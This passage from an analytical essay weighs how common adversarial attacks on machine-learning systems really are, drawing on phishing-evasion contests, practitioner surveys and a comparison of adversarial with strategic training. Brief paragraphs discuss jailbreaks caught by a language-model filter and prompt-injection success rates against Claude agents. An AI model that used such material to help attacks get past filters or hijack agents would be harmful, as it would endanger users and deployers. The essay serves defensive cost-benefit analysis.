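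Attackers who know their domain well may not need gradients to evade a model. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and that both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last, so an attacker who cares more about time than about queries might prefer the third-placed team's method.

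Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave an economic explanation in 2022, which Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He argued that finding the best adversarial change is cheap, but building a tool that produces many different attacks with no recognisable signature is expensive. He also asked why a company should prioritise adversarial examples when so many attacks that are more common already evade detection.

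Researchers still repeat the finding, and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites it for systems that look for intruders in network traffic. Outsiders can't see the gradients of such a system or freely query it, and the measurements it uses are linked, so an attacker can't change one without affecting others. According to the paper, the most practical attack is to make simple changes without any knowledge of the model.

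The lack of evidence that attackers use gradients does not prove that they don't, however. An adversarial example does not show how its maker found it, and an attacker who used gradients successfully would have no reason to announce it. Apruzzese and colleagues admit at the end of their 2023 presentation that they can't yet prove their claim.

The claim is also about how attackers alter inputs, not how often they do it. Inputs altered by guesswork count towards the attack rate too, so 10% of a spam filter's inputs could be attacks even if none of them were computed. The attack rate would then be high even though the attackers were weak, and the break-even formula treats frequency and skill separately.

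The attack rate can differ between parts of one system. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first layers of Facebook's spam defences block attacks that depend on large numbers of attempts, and only a few posts reach the deep-learning models in the last layer. Suppose a million posts include 20,000 attacks, a rate of 2%. If the early layers block 19,000 of the attacks and clear 950,000 harmless posts, 31,000 posts reach the last layer, of which 1,000 are attacks. The attack rate there is 3.2%, even though the early layers blocked 95% of the attacks. An organisation deciding whether to make one model robust should therefore measure the attack rate at that model.

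### What practitioners report

Surveys could reveal attacks that companies don't publish, but only if the people who answer can recognise an attack. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 lacked the right tools to secure their models, and most security engineers could not detect an attack on a model. Only two organisations chose adversarial examples as the attack that would affect them most, while ten chose poisoning. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with everyday phishing and malware.

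These answers show what organisations worried about, not how often anyone attacked them. The sample may overstate the concern, because 22 of the 28 organisations were in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, where security matters more than usual.

A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), asked practitioners directly about incidents. Of the 139 who answered, 24 (17.3%) had seen somebody get around one of their AI systems. But only five of the 24 described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four other security problems such as stolen computing power, and nine gave too little detail to tell.

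Three of the five attacks were evasion attacks. In one, job seekers flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked best. The other two were recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that they were deliberate. The survey therefore contains one fairly clear case of deliberate evasion among 139 practitioners.

This number could be too low. Fewer than a third of the participants said they knew about attacks on machine learning, so others may have mistaken an attack for an ordinary fault. Fewer than half said their organisation had used models in production for a year or more, which gave attackers little opportunity. The number could also be too high. Nine people declined to take part after looking at the questionnaire, some because they had never come across the subject, so people with nothing to report may be under-represented.

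A larger problem is that the survey counts practitioners who reported attacks, not inputs that were attacked. The practitioner who described the job seekers may have seen 50 manipulated applications or 50,000. Another participant had watched users test which comments a spam filter would block and share the results. The survey treats this as one incident, but it could involve thousands of attacked inputs.

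Smaller studies also suggest that some attacks happen without becoming widely known. Interviews conducted for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) found evidence of partly automated fraud against deployed models. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks on machine-learning systems are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. Since many practitioners know of no attacks, this could be true even if attacks are very rare.

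Forecasts of attacks have also been unreliable. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the research firm Gartner predicted in 2020 that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. The 2022 survey contains no evidence of attacks on that scale. Half of the participants thought an attack on their AI systems in the next year was unlikely or very unlikely, and 17% thought it likely or very likely.

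### Where attacks are routine and where they are rare

An average attack rate across all companies would be of little use even if someone could measure it, because attackers' motives differ so much. People who send spam, write malware or commit fraud have to get past detectors to make money, so the assumption that attacks are rare is probably wrong for these detectors.

A high attack rate is not enough to justify a robust phishing detector, because many of these evasions do little harm. Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people phishing pages that had got past Sigma's detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived most participants, even experts in information technology, while others were easy to recognise. Most of the hundreds of pages Sigma supplied were poorly made. If only one evasive page in five deceives its visitors, the average evasion does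 a fifth of the harm it would if all of them did, and the break-even attack rate is roughly five times as high.

There is little evidence of real attacks in medicine and driving. Finlayson and colleagues found strong motives for fraud in health care, but no sophisticated adversarial attacks. Health care had the most participants of any industry in the survey by Grosse and colleagues (18), but none of the three evasion incidents involved it. The survey's only vehicle cases were the two errors of doubtful origin. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the view that most known attacks in these fields are researchers' demonstrations. Attacks on a typical hospital classifier may be so rare that only their severity could justify a robust model.

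Public language models have many attackers, partly because users share jailbreaks that work. The final filter of Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of traffic, so it caught at most 50 attacks per 100,000 requests, which is 50 times the rate assumed in the earlier examples. The true figure is probably much lower because some refusals are mistakes. This limit covers only the weapons-related subjects that the filter guards, and it excludes attacks that succeeded.

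The number of successful prompt injections against an agent depends on how many it encounters as well as how often they succeed. In the tests described earlier, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. If one web page in 10,000 contained such an attack, an agent that read a million pages would encounter 100 of them. About five would succeed against Opus 4.5, while Opus 5 would have roughly a one-in-five chance of being compromised at all. If only one page in a million contained an attack, even Opus 4.5 would probably read them all without harm. The tests measure success rates, but measuring how often attacks are attempted would require monitoring real web pages and emails.

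### Paying for protection against the worst case

Attackers also differ in what they want. Adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who benefits from any wrong answer, but a seller on an online marketplace benefits only from errors that make a product look more expensive. *Adversaries with Incentives* (Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld, 2024) measured how much this difference matters.

With standard training on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, was 93.1% accurate on clean images. With adversarial training, it was 79.8% accurate on clean images and 45.5% accurate under worst-case attack. The adversarially trained network did better against opponents who gain from only one wrong answer for each class, such as "lorry" for every dog. Its accuracy against them averaged 69.9% and ranged from 59.8% to 77.3%, depending on which wrong answers they wanted. Against opponents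 with three useful wrong answers for each class, it averaged 58.5%.

The network lost 13.3 points of clean accuracy partly because it was trained to resist attacks that such opponents would never attempt. Ehrenberg and colleagues therefore propose *strategic training*, which uses the attack that the expected opponent would choose, rather than the worst possible attack. In one experiment, they assumed that the opponent wants the network to mistake an animal for a vehicle or vice versa. Strategic training takes about as much computation as adversarial training.

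The table shows the results, with break-even attack rates against the standard network if all errors do equal harm.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against expected opponent | Accuracy in worst case | Break-even, expected opponent | Break-even, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Adversarial | 79.8% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 16.5% | 22.6% |
| Strategic | 85.1% | 73.4% | 33.4% | 9.8% | 19.3% |

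Strategic training is better in every respect if the organisation has judged its opponent correctly. If the organisation is wrong and faces worst-case attackers, the strategically trained network resists fewer attacks than the adversarially trained one but makes fewer errors on ordinary inputs. It therefore remains the better choice unless attacks make up more than about 30% of inputs.

The benefit of strategic training depends on what the opponent wants. When Ehrenberg and colleagues assumed an opponent who wants a dog mistaken for another animal, strategic training raised accuracy under that attack only from 49.6% to 52.5%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points. The break-even rate stayed at about 21%. Worst-case attacks already tend to make a model mistake one animal for a similar one, so knowing that the opponent wants this kind of mistake adds little.

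On photographs of road signs, strategic training against an opponent who wants a sign mistaken for another of the same type gave higher accuracy than adversarial training. Accuracy was 64.9% compared with 55.4% under that attack, 92.0% compared with 90.9% on clean images, and 61.7% compared with 53.9% under worst-case attack. Adversarial training is designed for the worst case and should have given the higher accuracy there, so the version tested was probably not the strongest possible.

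All the attackers in these experiments know the network and use its gradients. Attackers without this knowledge are weaker, and *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found that even computed attacks work less well on commercial image services than research papers report. Weaker attacks raise the robust model's accuracy, but they also raise the standard model's. If attacks on the standard CIFAR-10 network succeed only 33% of the time, as in the experiments that Raff and colleagues cite, it classifies 67% of attacked images correctly. The adversarially trained network could hardly do better on attacked images than its 79.8% on clean ones, so its advantage would be at most about 13 points, and the break-even attack rate would be about 51%.

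Worst-case protection against attackers who guess is therefore not worth the lost accuracy and extra compute, even if they attack often. It is more worthwhile when attackers have their own copy of the model.

An organisation that has caught some attackers can measure the benefit more directly by running a robust model on the inputs that fooled its standard one. If the robust model gets 120 of 200 inputs right, it would have prevented 60% of those errors. Attackers would adapt once the organisation switched models, so the true benefit would probably be smaller.
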